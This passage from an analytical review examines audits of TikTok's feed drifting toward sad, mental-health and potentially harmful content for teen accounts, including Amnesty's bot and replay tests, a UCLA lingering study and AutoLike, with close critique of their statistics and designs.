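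In the US mental-health and narrowing groups, the average share rose steadily until it first peaked, between the fifth and eighth hours. Individual accounts differed a lot. Four of the five US mental-health accounts had days on which more than 60% of their videos carried a mental-health term, while the fifth stayed below 45%. Some accounts reached their first peak after 500 to 600 videos, in the second or third hour, while others took 1,500 to 2,000 videos. Accounts following identical rules got quite different feeds, which is another reason for caution about kentucky_96 and about groups of four.

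The narrowing accounts were meant to imitate a child who moves on to more extreme material. Halfway through, they stopped rewatching general mental-health videos and rewatched only those with a term from a shorter list. In the United States, the share of mental-health videos then fell. According to Amnesty, this happened because fewer than 1% of the videos in four of the five feeds carried a term from that list, so the accounts had almost nothing left to rewatch. This is an example of the first arrow of the estimate loop. The share stayed steadier for the Kenyan narrowing accounts, but TikTok had suspended all but two of them, and one of those two had drifted strongly before the change.

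The drop also suggests that the estimate of a user can fade when the account's viewing stops confirming it. A 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, whom Amnesty calls Luis, said that sad and depressing videos kept coming on days when he felt happy. This fits the bots' results if the estimate takes hours of viewing to fade but his mood can change overnight.

#### The mixed and baseline accounts

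The general-interest accounts, which ran at the same time as the others, make the evidence of drift much stronger. On average, mental-health terms stayed under 10% of what they received, with no lasting rise. A change in what everyone was posting that fortnight therefore can't explain the rise to 40–55% in the other accounts. Amnesty puts the difference at roughly tenfold.

The mixed accounts also watched every video with a mental-health term twice, as the mental-health accounts did, but their feeds didn't drift. Amnesty points out that their list had three times as many general-interest terms as mental-health terms, and that TikTok probably has far more videos on the general subjects. In the toy model, an account that lingers on animals, cooking and travel as readily as on sadness has an $r$ close to 1 for sad videos relative to those others. The result gives some support to TikTok's complaint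 about bots with only one interest, though a real teenager in a bad week may lose interest in animals and cooking.

Unexpectedly, three of the US baseline accounts received more mental-health videos than the mixed accounts did, with a peak of 12% over 50 consecutive videos. Amnesty suggests that some general-interest terms may also appear in descriptions of mental-health videos, or that TikTok promotes these videos widely because they get a lot of engagement. Both explanations should also apply to the mixed accounts, and each group had only five accounts, so chance seems at least as likely.

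#### How much of it was potentially harmful

Because a video with a mental-health term in its description isn't necessarily harmful, or even sad, Amnesty had people watch 540 videos from the feeds of mental-health and narrowing accounts. The videos came from 20-minute stretches on the first, sixth and tenth days. Three reviewers classified each video, and the majority decided. They judged 17% of the videos from the first day and 44% of those from the tenth to be potentially harmful.

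Across the whole sample the figure was 27%, or 147 videos. In nearly half of these, people spoke about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Amnesty counts them because it is concerned about the cumulative effect of many such videos on someone who is already struggling. About 4% of the sample was worrying even as individual videos. Fifteen videos glamorised, romanticised or trivialised depression, anxiety, self-harm or suicide, and five encouraged self-harm or suicide or mentioned plans for it.

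Amnesty states that after five to six hours, almost one in two videos in the interested accounts' feeds was "mental health-related and potentially harmful". This is based on the 40–55% of videos that had one of the terms in their description. In the sample, reviewers judged 62% of the videos with a term and 18% of those without one to be potentially harmful. If the same proportions held at the peak, about 36–42% of the feed would have been potentially harmful.

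Amnesty argues that its count of terms understates the problem, because only 21% of the sample carried a term while 27% was potentially harmful. By the same arithmetic, however, the count overstates the harmful share once more than about a third of the videos carry a term. This calculation may put the harmful share too low, since videos without a term are probably harmful more often in a feed that has drifted. The reviewers' 44% for the tenth day is a more direct measure, but it comes from only a few short stretches of viewing.

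#### The accounts run by hand

Researchers also ran three accounts by hand for an hour each, one each for Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. They watched videos related to sadness or mental health two or three times. These feeds changed much faster than the bots' feeds did. The US account reached its 20th video in less than three minutes, and 57% of the videos from that one onward were about mental health. On the Philippine account, 58% of the videos from the 12th minute onward related to anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide. The Kenyan feed took 20 minutes to change, but 72% of its videos in the remaining 40 minutes were about mental health struggles.

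Amnesty's explanation for the gap is that a person can recognise a relevant video from its images, music, speech and on-screen text, while the bots could use only its description. In the sample, about half of the potentially harmful videos had no term from the list, so the bots would have skipped them. The bots would also have rewatched 11% of the irrelevant videos because those contained a term. Both errors weaken the preference that TikTok could infer, which lowers $r$ and slows the drift. Some of the gap could have other causes, since the people sometimes watched a video three times and each country had only one account.

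#### Limitations and TikTok's replies

Amnesty acknowledges that 40 accounts were too few for statistical tests, so it only describes the differences between groups. The audit covered only English-language content, although many young people in Kenya and the Philippines also watch videos in other languages. The bots also chose what to rewatch using the same list of terms that the researchers used to decide what to count. A feed could therefore score highly because TikTok had matched the hashtags, even if the videos were mild. The rise from 17% to 44% that the reviewers found is the best evidence against this, because they judged the content of the videos.

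TikTok wrote to Amnesty in July 2023 that it interrupts repetitive patterns so that users don't see clusters of videos that may be fine to watch occasionally. In an October letter, it said these systems covered topics like misery, hopelessness and sadness, and that it was adding more mental-health topics. TikTok also used that letter to dispute several claims about privacy and advertising in a companion report, but it didn't challenge the audit's percentages. Amnesty replied that the repeated peaks in its data were evidence that TikTok wasn't interrupting these patterns effectively. The peaks do show that TikTok's systems failed to keep the share low, but only TikTok could test how much higher it would have been without them.

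In a later follow-up report, *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025), Amnesty International wrote that the feed "clearly picks up on a person's emotional state". TikTok called the suggestion that it knows and uses this state "a mischaracterization of how our platform works". TikTok could be right about its system and the drift would be no smaller, since the feeds of Amnesty's bots drifted even though the bots had no emotional state. The report also quotes TikTok's 2024 risk assessment for the European Union, which accepts that concentrated content may cause harm "by inadvertently reinforcing a negative personal experience for some viewers", even if the content breaks no rules.

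### Why 93% and "almost one in two" are different measures

| | Wall Street Journal | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Amnesty International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known figure | 93% | One every 39 seconds | Almost one in two |
| Accounts behind it | One bot | Four accounts run by hand | Bots interested in mental health |
| Sign of interest | Pausing and rewatching | Ten seconds of watching and a like | Rewatching |
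| What it counts | Videos about sadness or depression | Videos about mental health or body image, per unit of time | Videos with a mental-health term in the description |
| When | After the first 224 videos | Over the first 30 minutes | After five to six hours |
| Baseline account | No | No | Yes |

The 93% figure covers one bot's feed after it had shifted and excludes the 224 videos before that. "Almost one in two" is an average across several bots, some of which had drifted much further than others by then, and it is close to a peak. Over all ten days, mental-health terms appeared in at least 20% of the videos that each US mental-health account received.

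The testers scrolled at different rates, so it is easier to compare how quickly feeds changed in videos than in minutes. The feed of the Journal's bot, Kentucky_96, shifted toward sad content after 224 videos, while Amnesty's fastest bots reached their first peak in such content after 500 to 600. This difference doesn't show that TikTok's system had slowed by 2023. The Journal's bot could recognise images as well as hashtags, so it probably missed fewer relevant videos. The figures also mark different points, and one topic may overtake another well before it peaks.

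Amnesty's three hand-run accounts are the closest match to kentucky_96. They too began with empty histories and lingered on sad videos, and their feeds too shifted within the first hour. After that, 57–72% of the videos they were shown were about mental health. This is lower than kentucky_96's 93%, but the change that TikTok announced in December 2021 may not be the reason. Each figure comes from a single account, and the Journal counted sadness in general while Amnesty counted mental health. To find out whether TikTok's feed had improved, someone would have had to run the same script with the same labels in both years.

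## Does TikTok return more sad videos than an account has watched?

In the 2021–2023 audits, the feed determined how many sad videos an account could watch, so nobody could tell how many more TikTok recommended in response to a given amount of viewing. Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a follow-up to its 2023 audit, measured this in France. Researchers gave new accounts a prerecorded viewing history and counted the sad videos that TikTok recommended next. The result can be expressed as an amplification ratio, which is a category's share of the recommendations divided by its share of the videos the account had watched.

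### Three accounts run by hand

The history came from an earlier part of the study. In July and August 2025, Amnesty opened three accounts in France, two female and one male, all with their age given as 13. A researcher scrolled through their For You feeds for three to four hours, in hour-long sessions on different days. The rule was to watch posts about sadness or mental health twice and skip everything else.

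All three accounts received sad videos within the first five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours. In the third or fourth hour, both female accounts received videos that stated or alluded to suicide methods. None of the videos appeared to come from mental health professionals or support organisations.

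TikTok had nothing to infer an interest from in the first five minutes, so the sad videos it showed then are not evidence of drift. The change over the next 15 minutes is evidence of drift, and it is hard to attribute to chance because it happened in all three feeds. But "up to half" describes only the most affected feed, and the three accounts had no manually run baseline account for comparison.

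### Replaying one account's history

Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University helped run the automated test. According to Northeastern's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*, the test was meant to show whether the progression was limited to the three accounts or reflected a wider problem.

The researchers first exported one manually run account's watch history from TikTok. They worked out how long the account had spent on each video from the time before the next one started. If more than five minutes passed, they assumed the session had ended. They left out the last video of each session because they couldn't tell how long it had played.

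The researchers then created a new account, again with a stated age of 13, used a VPN to place it in France, and logged in on a physical Android phone. A program made the account watch the first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos of the exported history, depending on the account, each for as long as the original account had. The researchers waited 30 minutes for TikTok to update its user estimate. They then requested recommendations eight at a time until they had at least 201, without sending TikTok any information about watching or skipping them.

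Before starting the next account, the researchers cleared the app's data, uninstalled the app and changed the phone's advertising ID. Two accounts replayed each length of history. Including the baseline accounts, which watched only harmless videos, there were 12 accounts.

Most audits change the feed they measure. Kaplan and colleagues explain that an account that skips through its feed to record it will receive fewer videos on the topic, and one that watches them will receive more. The researchers found that they could avoid this by repeatedly calling the app's channel for requesting videos without reporting any viewing.

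The same paper includes a check on the replay method. One account watched cooking videos in its feed, and the researchers replayed its history to TikTok from four new accounts. All four received considerably more cooking videos than three baseline accounts, and they didn't differ statistically significantly from one another or from the original. The check could have missed moderate differences, though. With 200 videos per account and a cooking share of 30%, for instance, the 99% confidence interval for that share would extend about 8 percentage points either way. TikTok may also treat sadness differently from cooking, because it says it breaks up clusters of sad videos.

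### What came back

Amnesty graphed the share of sad videos in the replayed history (horizontal axis) against the share in the 402 recommendations that the two accounts received in total (vertical axis). A point on the diagonal means that TikTok recommended the same share of sad videos as the account had watched. A point above it means that TikTok recommended a larger share, which is amplification. If the points lie below the diagonal but rise from left to right, accounts that watch more sad videos are recommended more of them, but still a smaller share than they watched.

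Sad videos were clearly over-represented in the recommendations. Amnesty gives figures for two of the five histories, which are enough to calculate the ratios and rough 95% intervals.

| Sad share of the replayed history | Sad share of the recommendations | Rough 95% interval | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | almost 13% | 10–16% | about 2.6 |
| 7.6% | 16% | 12–20% | about 2.1 |

The interval for 16% comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

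$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{402}} \approx 0.036$$

The uncertainty is 3.6 points either way, so even the bottom of the range is well above 7.6%. The two recommendation shares differ by only 3 points, and the uncertainty in that difference is about 5 points, so they don't show that the ratio falls as the history gets sadder.

When reviewers disagreed about whether a recommended video was sad, Amnesty didn't count it, which lowers the ratio. Another labelling rule raises the ratio. Amnesty counted any sad video among the recommendations, but counted one in the replayed history only if the original account had watched it for more than 1.75 times its length. If the researcher had accidentally skipped one sad video in five, the history would have been about 6.1% sad instead of 4.9%, and the ratio would drop from 2.6 to 2.1.

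Accounts that had watched videos about self-harm and suicidal thoughts later received more of them, but the effect was weaker than for sad videos. The highest combined share of sad and self-harm videos was 21.4%, or 86 of 402 recommendations.

TikTok told Northeastern University that the experiment was "designed to reach a predetermined result". The researchers did choose a viewing history that showed an interest in sadness, but that choice didn't determine how strongly the feed would respond. TikTok also said that 95% of what the bots received had nothing to do with self-harm. This is compatible with Amnesty's findings, because the main effect was in sad videos, which the 95% figure doesn't measure. It also means that about one video in 20 did relate to self-harm, in the feeds of accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real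 Social Media Design Change?*, reports that TikTok has also disputed the European Commission's preliminary finding of November 2026 that it did too little about such risks.

### What a ratio above 2 means

Amnesty International (2025) wrote in its press release that TikTok's system "more than doubled the share" of sad content. The starting share of 4.9% is for the whole replayed history, including the videos that the original account skipped. An account can show a strong interest in sad videos even if they are a small part of what it was shown, so the doubling does not show that TikTok returns twice as much sad content as a user shows interest in.

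A platform that only copied the mix of videos an account lingered on could therefore produce ratios like these. With the same round numbers as before, the toy model would turn 4.9% into about 11% and 7.6% into about 15%, both within the intervals in the table. The match doesn't validate the model, whose numbers are arbitrary, but it shows that a ratio of 2 can arise without TikTok's system specially favoring sad videos.

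Whether sad videos also made up a larger share of what TikTok returned than of what the account rewatched depends on how many videos it rewatched in all, since it rewatched other mental-health videos too. If it rewatched a tenth of its history, sad videos would be about half of the rewatched videos, much more than the 13% TikTok returned. If it rewatched 60%, sad videos would be only about 8% of the rewatched videos, and TikTok would have amplified them by this measure as well.

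The ratio is also hard to interpret when an account has watched very little sad content. The hand-run accounts received some sad videos before they had signalled any preference, and an account that has watched none will have an infinite ratio if it receives even one. The difference between the two shares may be more informative. In both reported cases, the sad share of recommendations was about 8 points higher than the replayed share (13% against 4.9%, and 16% against 7.6%). The two results therefore fit "8 points more" at least as well as "twice as many". For an account whose history is 30% sad, the first would mean about 38% sad recommendations and the second 60%.

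Amnesty also found that recommended sad videos had significantly fewer views and comments than harmless ones, and that self-harm videos had fewer likes as well. This suggests that the extra sad videos didn't simply come from the popular material TikTok shows everyone. Amnesty suggests that personalisation lets potentially harmful videos reach these accounts even though they are less popular. That is plausible, but sad videos may also be less popular across TikTok as a whole.

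### The weaknesses of a single history

All ten replay accounts used the same history. The five history lengths aren't independent tests either, because the 393-video history contains the 300-video one, which contains the 250-video one, and so on. An unusually influential song or creator in the original account's first 150 videos would therefore affect every point on the graph. Sapiezynski and Kaplan concluded that the problem was systemic, according to Northeastern University. Replaying one history on ten accounts gives good evidence that TikTok's response to that history wasn't a fluke, but little evidence of how it responds to other people's histories. Sapiezynski cautioned that the results might differ in English, where TikTok may spend more on moderation.

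In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) took viewing histories from 125 real YouTube users, most of them consumers of far-right videos. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with what the user had watched, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the users had watched. The gap was small for users who watched centrist news and large for heavy consumers of far-right videos, a difference that a study of one user couldn't have found. The result doesn't contradict Amnesty's, because it concerns politics on a site where people choose what to click, but it shows that a recommender's effect can depend heavily on whose history it receives.

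Even for this one history, the intervals in the table are too narrow. They were calculated as if the 402 recommendations were independent draws, but the recommendations came from two accounts, and accounts with identical behaviour can receive very different feeds. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran pairs of identical accounts in 2021 that didn't interact with their feeds, and about two thirds of the posts in each pair differed. In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags in the feeds of accounts that behaved alike and found an average similarity of 11%, ranging from 2% to 28%.

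Those studies compared individual posts and hashtags. Two feeds could share no videos and still both be 16% sad, so Amnesty's measure may be much less noisy than theirs, though it probably has some noise. If the underlying sad share typically varied by 4 points (one standard deviation) between accounts with the same history, the interval around 16% would widen from ±3.6 points to about ±6.6. Its lower end would then be just over 9%, only slightly above the 7.6% in the history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated their experiment an average of 2.6 times per user to account for this kind of variation, and could also average over many users.

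The upward slope of the graph is also hard to interpret because longer histories were sadder. Accounts that had watched a larger share of sad videos had also given TikTok more evidence of every kind, had got further into a drifting feed, and may have replayed darker or more specialised videos. Any of these could lead to more sad recommendations. To separate the effect of length from that of the share of sad videos, researchers could replay 300 videos every time and replace some of the sad ones with neutral ones, or keep the sad share fixed and change the length. The existing test shows that TikTok responds to the history as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of each additional sad video.

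When the researchers exported the new accounts' watch histories, 10–15% of the replayed videos were missing, which left 132, 181, 217, 266 and 355 videos in the five histories. Amnesty doesn't know why. To correct for the gap, the researchers counted only the videos that appeared in the exports. Exported histories don't always have such gaps. Those of the bots that Mosnar and colleagues ran on TikTok's website matched the bots' viewing almost exactly.

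This correction works if the recommender also never received the missing views. If it did receive them, the share of sad videos in its input could have been higher than the recorded share. In the 300-video history, 266 videos registered. If 4.9% of those (13 videos) were sad, and the 34 missing videos were twice as likely to be sad, the true share would be about 5.4%, and the ratio would fall only from 2.6 to 2.4. The amplification would disappear only if about 26 of the 34 missing videos were sad, which is very unlikely when only about one in 20 of the others were.

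Northeastern University reports that the hand-run and automated accounts saw similar amounts of sad and depressive content, but Amnesty's own report describes the automated feeds as less affected. It gives two possible reasons. Some of the original videos had disappeared from TikTok by the time of the replay, and a real user's phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did.

Neither reason fully explains why the replayed histories contained so few sad videos. If up to half of a manually run account's feed was sad after 20 minutes, a history of several hundred videos from one of those accounts should contain far more than 5–8% sad videos. Perhaps the account used for the replay drifted less than the others, or the reviewers in the automated test applied a much stricter label. Either way, the 21.4% and "up to half" figures shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same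 thing. A stricter label affects the amplification ratio less because it lowers both of the shares being compared.

### Why replay is still the better test of the estimate loop

With live accounts, a chance difference in the first few minutes can grow, because an account that receives more sad videos watches more of them and then receives even more. Accounts that watched more sad videos would also be recommended more, but it would be hard to tell which caused which. If a person is using the account, their mood may also affect what they watch.

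Replay breaks this circle because the history is complete before the new account exists. The researcher's mood may have influenced the original recording, but the program plays the same videos for the same number of seconds whatever TikTok recommends. So when the replay accounts receive more sad videos than they watched, neither a mood loop nor a tester who expects that result can be responsible. That leaves the part of the estimate loop in which lingering changes the user estimate and the estimate changes the next feed.

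The method measures only one step of the feedback loop, because the new account never watches the videos that TikTok recommends to it. Multiplying by the amplification ratio repeatedly would therefore be a mistake. At 2.6 per step, a feed that began with 5% sad videos would reach 88% after three steps and more than 100% after four, so the ratio has to fall as the feed gets sadder. For an account that lingers on every sad video, drift stops where the curve on Amnesty's graph would meet the diagonal, which marks equal shares of sad videos watched and recommended. Both of Amnesty's results are well above that line. To find the crossing, researchers would have to replay much sadder histories or let the new accounts keep watching under a fixed rule.

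## Which behaviour and which kind of content drive the drift?

Amnesty's replay test gave TikTok a whole viewing history at once, so it couldn't separate the effect of lingering on some videos from that of skipping others, or the effect of a video's subject from that of its tone. Other audits have varied these things one at a time.

### Lingering, skipping and passive watching

Jamie and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), ran their audit from 1 to 7 January 2026, with 30 new accounts that appeared to be in the United States. On the first day, every account made two searches. Half the accounts searched for phrases that express loneliness and depression, and the other half searched for phrases that ask for help or advice. Each account watched seven results per search, for 10 to 15 seconds each. After that, it only scrolled through the For You feed, 40 videos a day.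 The team recorded 8,727 videos in all.

A language model used a screenshot of each video to classify it as about mental health or not. This took several seconds, so accounts stayed on every video for at least about 7 seconds. Each account's next action depended on which of three rules it followed. None of the accounts liked videos or followed creators.

| Rule | Time on mental-health videos | Time on other videos | Mental-health share after a distress search | Mental-health share after a help search |
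|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linger | about 32 seconds | about 7 seconds | 45% | 45% |
| Avoid | about 7 seconds | about 32 seconds | 13% | 11% |
| Passive | 6–8 seconds | 6–8 seconds | 20% | 16% |

This is the cleanest demonstration of the estimate loop so far. All the accounts started in the same way, and within each type of search they differed only in how long they spent on which videos. The avoiding accounts also lingered for an extra 25 seconds, but only on videos that weren't about mental health. The passive accounts provide the comparison that the Wall Street Journal's kentucky_96 account lacked. Because the accounts' rules stayed fixed all week, a change of mood can't explain why the feeds diverged.

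Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Ten accounts followed each rule, and the lingering accounts' share had a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points between sessions. Even if seven days of data from an account were no more informative than one, the 27-point gap between lingering and passive accounts would be more than four standard errors.

The main gap in the design is that every group did the opening search. Jamie and colleagues treat the mental-health videos that kept appearing in the avoiding and passive feeds as a lasting effect of that search. They may be right, but the videos could also be part of what TikTok shows everyone, or partly false positives from the classifier. Only accounts that never searched could settle it. The audit also can't show how lingering would affect the feed of a completely blank account, although the feeds of kentucky_96 and Amnesty's bots drifted without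 any search.

It is also unclear how much the share of sensitive content in the lingering accounts' feeds rose. Sensitive content made up 31–36% of what every group saw on the first day, and about 42% of what the lingering accounts saw on the seventh. The rise is modest if the first-day figure covers only the feed. If it also includes the search results, which were 14 of that day's 54 videos, the feed itself may have started at only 7–14%.

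#### What the wording of the search changed

Among the accounts that lingered, the type of search made no difference to the number of mental-health videos, but it changed how many videos were potentially harmful, meaning they might normalise harmful behaviour, spread misinformation or make distress worse. These made up 27% of all videos after a distress search and 18% after a help search, when supportive videos outnumbered them. The largest groups of potentially harmful videos featured misleading self-diagnosis and dismissive cheerfulness that discourages people from seeking treatment. Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common, but they appeared after both types of search.

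Asking for help therefore gave only a little protection. Avoiding the subject also helped less than one would expect from the 11–13% figure. The avoiding accounts received about a quarter as many mental-health videos as the lingering accounts, but nearly half as many potentially harmful ones (10% of the total against 22.5%). So a larger share of the mental-health videos they did receive was potentially harmful.

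The study's appendix also gives a much higher figure: 42% of the videos in the lingering accounts' feeds were potentially harmful when search results are left out. This is inconsistent with the other figures, because search results were only 14 of the roughly 294 videos each account saw, so leaving them out could have raised the share from 22.5% to 24% at most.

### What a search does on its own

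A larger audit tested the effect of searching without lingering on videos. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, collected 36,971 videos in France, Italy and Sweden. They used accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, three for each combination of country and age. In April 2026, the accounts scrolled through their feeds, searched for terms related to harmful content, and then scrolled again.

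A language model judged 35–56% of the search results to be harmful, compared with 7–44% of the feed just before the search. The increase was clear in ten of the twelve combinations, but not for the Italian accounts aged 13 and 16, whose feeds were already 34–44% harmful. In all twelve, the harmful share of the feed after the search was within a few percentage points of its level before.

Saffari and Pierri conclude that "keyword search, not recommender amplification, is the dominant harm-exposure pathway" in their audit. That conclusion depends heavily on the design, because their script waited only half a second to a second between scrolls, whatever was on the screen, which gave the recommender almost nothing to amplify. Alongside the UCLA finding, the result still suggests that typing words into the search box does little to the feed by itself, and that any effect the search had on the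 UCLA accounts' feeds came from watching 14 of the results.

The two audits differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Saffari and Pierri searched for subjects such as gambling, nudity, drugs and disordered eating, but not for self-harm or depression. They also measured the feed straight after the search, when TikTok may not yet have taken it into account. Each before-and-after figure comes from about 100 videos. For the French 13-year-olds, the share before the search was 9.5%, with an interval from 3% to 19%, so they could easily have missed a lasting rise of five points.

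### How much lingering does it take?

In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tested how lingering for different lengths of time affected the feed, using bots that favoured popular subjects such as food, pets and gaming. Watching matching videos for half their length and the rest for a quarter had little effect. Watching matching videos twice and the rest once had only a slightly larger effect. When the bots played matching videos four times, the share of such videos in the feed rose strongly.

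Mosnar and colleagues infer that watching only part of a video has little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the UCLA result. The UCLA accounts lingered for about 32 seconds, and the TikTok videos that Baumann and colleagues collected in 2024 averaged 79 seconds, so many of the UCLA viewings must have stopped well before the end.

How long an account watches matching videos relative to its other videos may matter more. In the two tests with weak effects, the bots watched matching videos for twice as long as the others. In the test with a strong effect, they watched them for four times as long, and the UCLA accounts did so for about four and a half times as long. Two audits are weak evidence for a general rule, but this one would be consistent with engineering papers that propose judging each viewing against the user's own habits. If it holds, someone who scrolls quickly can send a strong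 signal by stopping for half a minute.

For bots that liked matching videos, by contrast, the share of those videos in their feeds fell over roughly the first 1,000 videos, then rose above the share in the feeds of bots that watched them for longer. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that after a like, TikTok first tries other subjects and only later shows more of what was liked. However, TikTok's records were missing most of these bots' likes, so the pattern may have had another cause. It also conflicts with the next audit, in which liking matching videos brought more of them within 100 videos.

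### Sad videos, or videos about sadness?

If an account lingers on a tearful video about depression, TikTok might recommend more videos about mental health, including hopeful ones, or more sad videos, including ones about dying pets. Le and colleagues designed AutoLike partly to find out which it does.

In its full form, AutoLike gives each video two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely it fits a chosen topic and one for how negative it is. The auditor sets a goal, such as a score of 1 on both. After each action, the program looks at the next video TikTok shows and calculates a reward

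$$R = 1 - \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $d$ is the distance between that video's scores and the goal, and $\sqrt{2}$ is the largest distance possible. A video that scores 0.6 for topic and 0.8 for negativity earns about 0.68. A cheerful, unrelated one that scores 0.1 on both earns 0.10. The program keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action tends to bring, and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

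Learning this way takes thousands of videos for each goal. A thousand videos would take at least eight hours, and TikTok's bot detection interrupts long sessions. Le and colleagues therefore used a fixed rule instead of learning for their TikTok runs, so these accounts were scripted. The program liked a video if a classifier's confidence that it fitted the goal was above 0.5, or 0.6 when the goal combined a topic with a tone, and skipped it otherwise. It continued for at least 100 videos and until it had liked four of the last ten. It then skipped 50 more to test whether the feed would change back.

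Each goal had one run of about 150 videos. A control account scrolled through 200 videos without liking any, and the same classifier labelled them.

| What the account liked | Matching videos compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Pets | about 3 times as many |
| Sports | about twice as many |
| Sad videos on any subject | no visible difference |
| Sad videos about mental health | twice as many, rising to 3 times |
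| Sad videos about pets, cats or weather | roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many |

The sad mental-health run reached twice the control's count after 125 videos. It then rose to three times the control's count during the final stretch, when the account skipped about 50 videos in a row. In this run at least, skipping didn't reverse the drift.

Le and colleagues conjecture from the failure of the purely sad run that TikTok's system learns topics, not sentiments. For example, an account that likes every sad video might like one about a sick dog, one about a divorce and one about a flood. A system that tracks topics would then show it more videos about dogs, couples and weather. Most of those would be cheerful or neutral, so the share of sad videos would hardly change.

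### Why did kentucky_96's feed fill with sadness?

Kentucky_96 also had sadness as an interest, and its feed ended up 93% sad or depressive. This result needs an explanation if TikTok learns only topics.

The most obvious difference is that AutoLike pressed the like button, whereas kentucky_96 paused and rewatched. This can't be the whole explanation, because likes were enough to triple the number of pet videos. But AutoLike's signal was probably weak. To identify each video, the program used TikTok's share feature, a possible sign of interest, even on videos it then skipped. It also had to stay on each video while the classifier worked. Both would make the signals from liked and skipped videos more similar. In the toy model, growth starts only when a preference is strong enough, so a weakened signal that was still sufficient for pet videos might have been insufficient for a vaguer interest.

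"Sad" was also a vague interest. When checking the classifier, Le and colleagues counted anger, yelling and violence as negative, along with sadness. The classifier worked from a video's description and a transcript of its sound, so it could miss the mood of a silent, slow-moving video. Kentucky_96 looked for hashtags and images related to sadness or depression, so it lingered on videos that creators had marked as belonging together. According to 9to5Mac, the first of these videos gave TikTok clues in its author, audio track, description and hashtags. All of these can link a video to similar ones without anyone assessing its mood.

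The sad run may also have been too short to show a drift. It ended after about 175 videos, whereas depression overtook relationships in kentucky_96's feed only after 224. With a single run per goal, chance could also have hidden a moderate effect. If a fifth of the control's videos counted as sad, the uncertainty in the difference between the two accounts would be about 8 percentage points, even before allowing for variation between the feeds of identical accounts. A rise from 20% to 27% would therefore have gone undetected. The run is evidence against a doubling of sad videos, but not against a slower drift.

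AutoLike's other runs don't fit the conjecture neatly either. Le and colleagues went back to the run that liked sad videos about cats, counted all the sad videos in it, whatever their subject, and found 2.2 times as many as in the control. The run on sad pet videos had 1.4 times as many. The smaller figure could be noise. The larger one suggests that liking sad videos about a specific subject can bring in sad videos about other subjects, though it too comes from one account.

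### Can a feed learn something finer than a topic?

After the first day of the UCLA audit, the lingering accounts all followed the same rule and treated hopeful and despairing mental-health videos alike. The distress searches still led to more potentially harmful videos, and this difference widened during the week. If TikTok had recorded only "mental health", the feeds should have ended up with the same mix. Its estimate must therefore have retained something narrower than the topic, perhaps tone, or just different groups of creators and tags within the topic.

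Political opinion offers a parallel, since two videos can share a subject and take opposite sides. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave accounts an interest in one side of US politics. Each account found 25 suitable videos through searches, then watched, liked and bookmarked them. For 15 days it did the same with matching videos in its feed. Accounts on both sides received mostly videos from their own side and only occasional ones from the other. TikTok's system can therefore separate two positions on one subject, at least when an account keeps responding to only one of them. In AutoLike's purely sad run, the system had the harder task of recognising one tone across many subjects.

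There is some evidence that YouTube's recommender can pick up sentiment, which weakens any general claim that recommenders can't. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) gave simulated accounts preferences for certain emotions and let them choose videos accordingly. They found that the recommendations reinforced negative emotions. But YouTube is a different system from TikTok and Instagram, and these accounts selected their own videos.

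The choice between topic and tone also matters less than it seems to, because sadness is partly a topic on TikTok. An 18-year-old student in the Philippines told Amnesty International that when he watches a sad video he can relate to, his whole feed turns sad, and he had a nickname for that part of TikTok. Sad videos like these form a genre with its own songs, captions, regular creators and audience, so the system can group them by who watches them. It would not have a shared audience to use in grouping a video of a sick dog with one of a flood, which are both sad but otherwise unrelated.

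This would explain why kentucky_96's feed drifted and AutoLike's did not. TikTok's system would only need to predict that an account will keep watching a certain kind of video, not infer anyone's mood, although among real users that prediction may well correlate with low mood.

Auditors could test the genre explanation by having one group of accounts linger on sad videos with the genre's usual music and tags, and another group linger on equally sad videos without them, on many subjects. If only the first group's feeds drifted, the system would be responding to the genre. If both groups' feeds drifted, it would have to be picking up tone more generally. Each group would need several accounts, and viewing time would be a better signal than likes.

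In Amnesty's replay test, sad videos increased more than videos about self-harm and suicidal thoughts did. Moderation could explain the difference, or there may be fewer such videos to recommend.

### Does TikTok amplify sadness more than other interests?

Drift toward sad videos does not by itself show that TikTok treats sadness differently from other topics. In AutoLike, pet videos tripled, an increase at least as large as the one for sad mental-health videos. Baumann and colleagues ran bots in the summer of 2024 and found strong drift for two other ordinary interests, gaming and food. Each bot watched about 3,000 videos over a week. When a language model classified a video as matching the bot's interest, based on its description and hashtags, the bot liked it, replayed it up to three times and followed its creator. The bot left all other videos after 5–10% of their length.

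Gaming videos made up 67% of what the gaming bots received. Food videos made up 52% of what the food bots received, but only 2–4% of what several of the gaming bots received. The share of videos matching a bot's interest began to rise after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food, and within the first 200 in most feeds.

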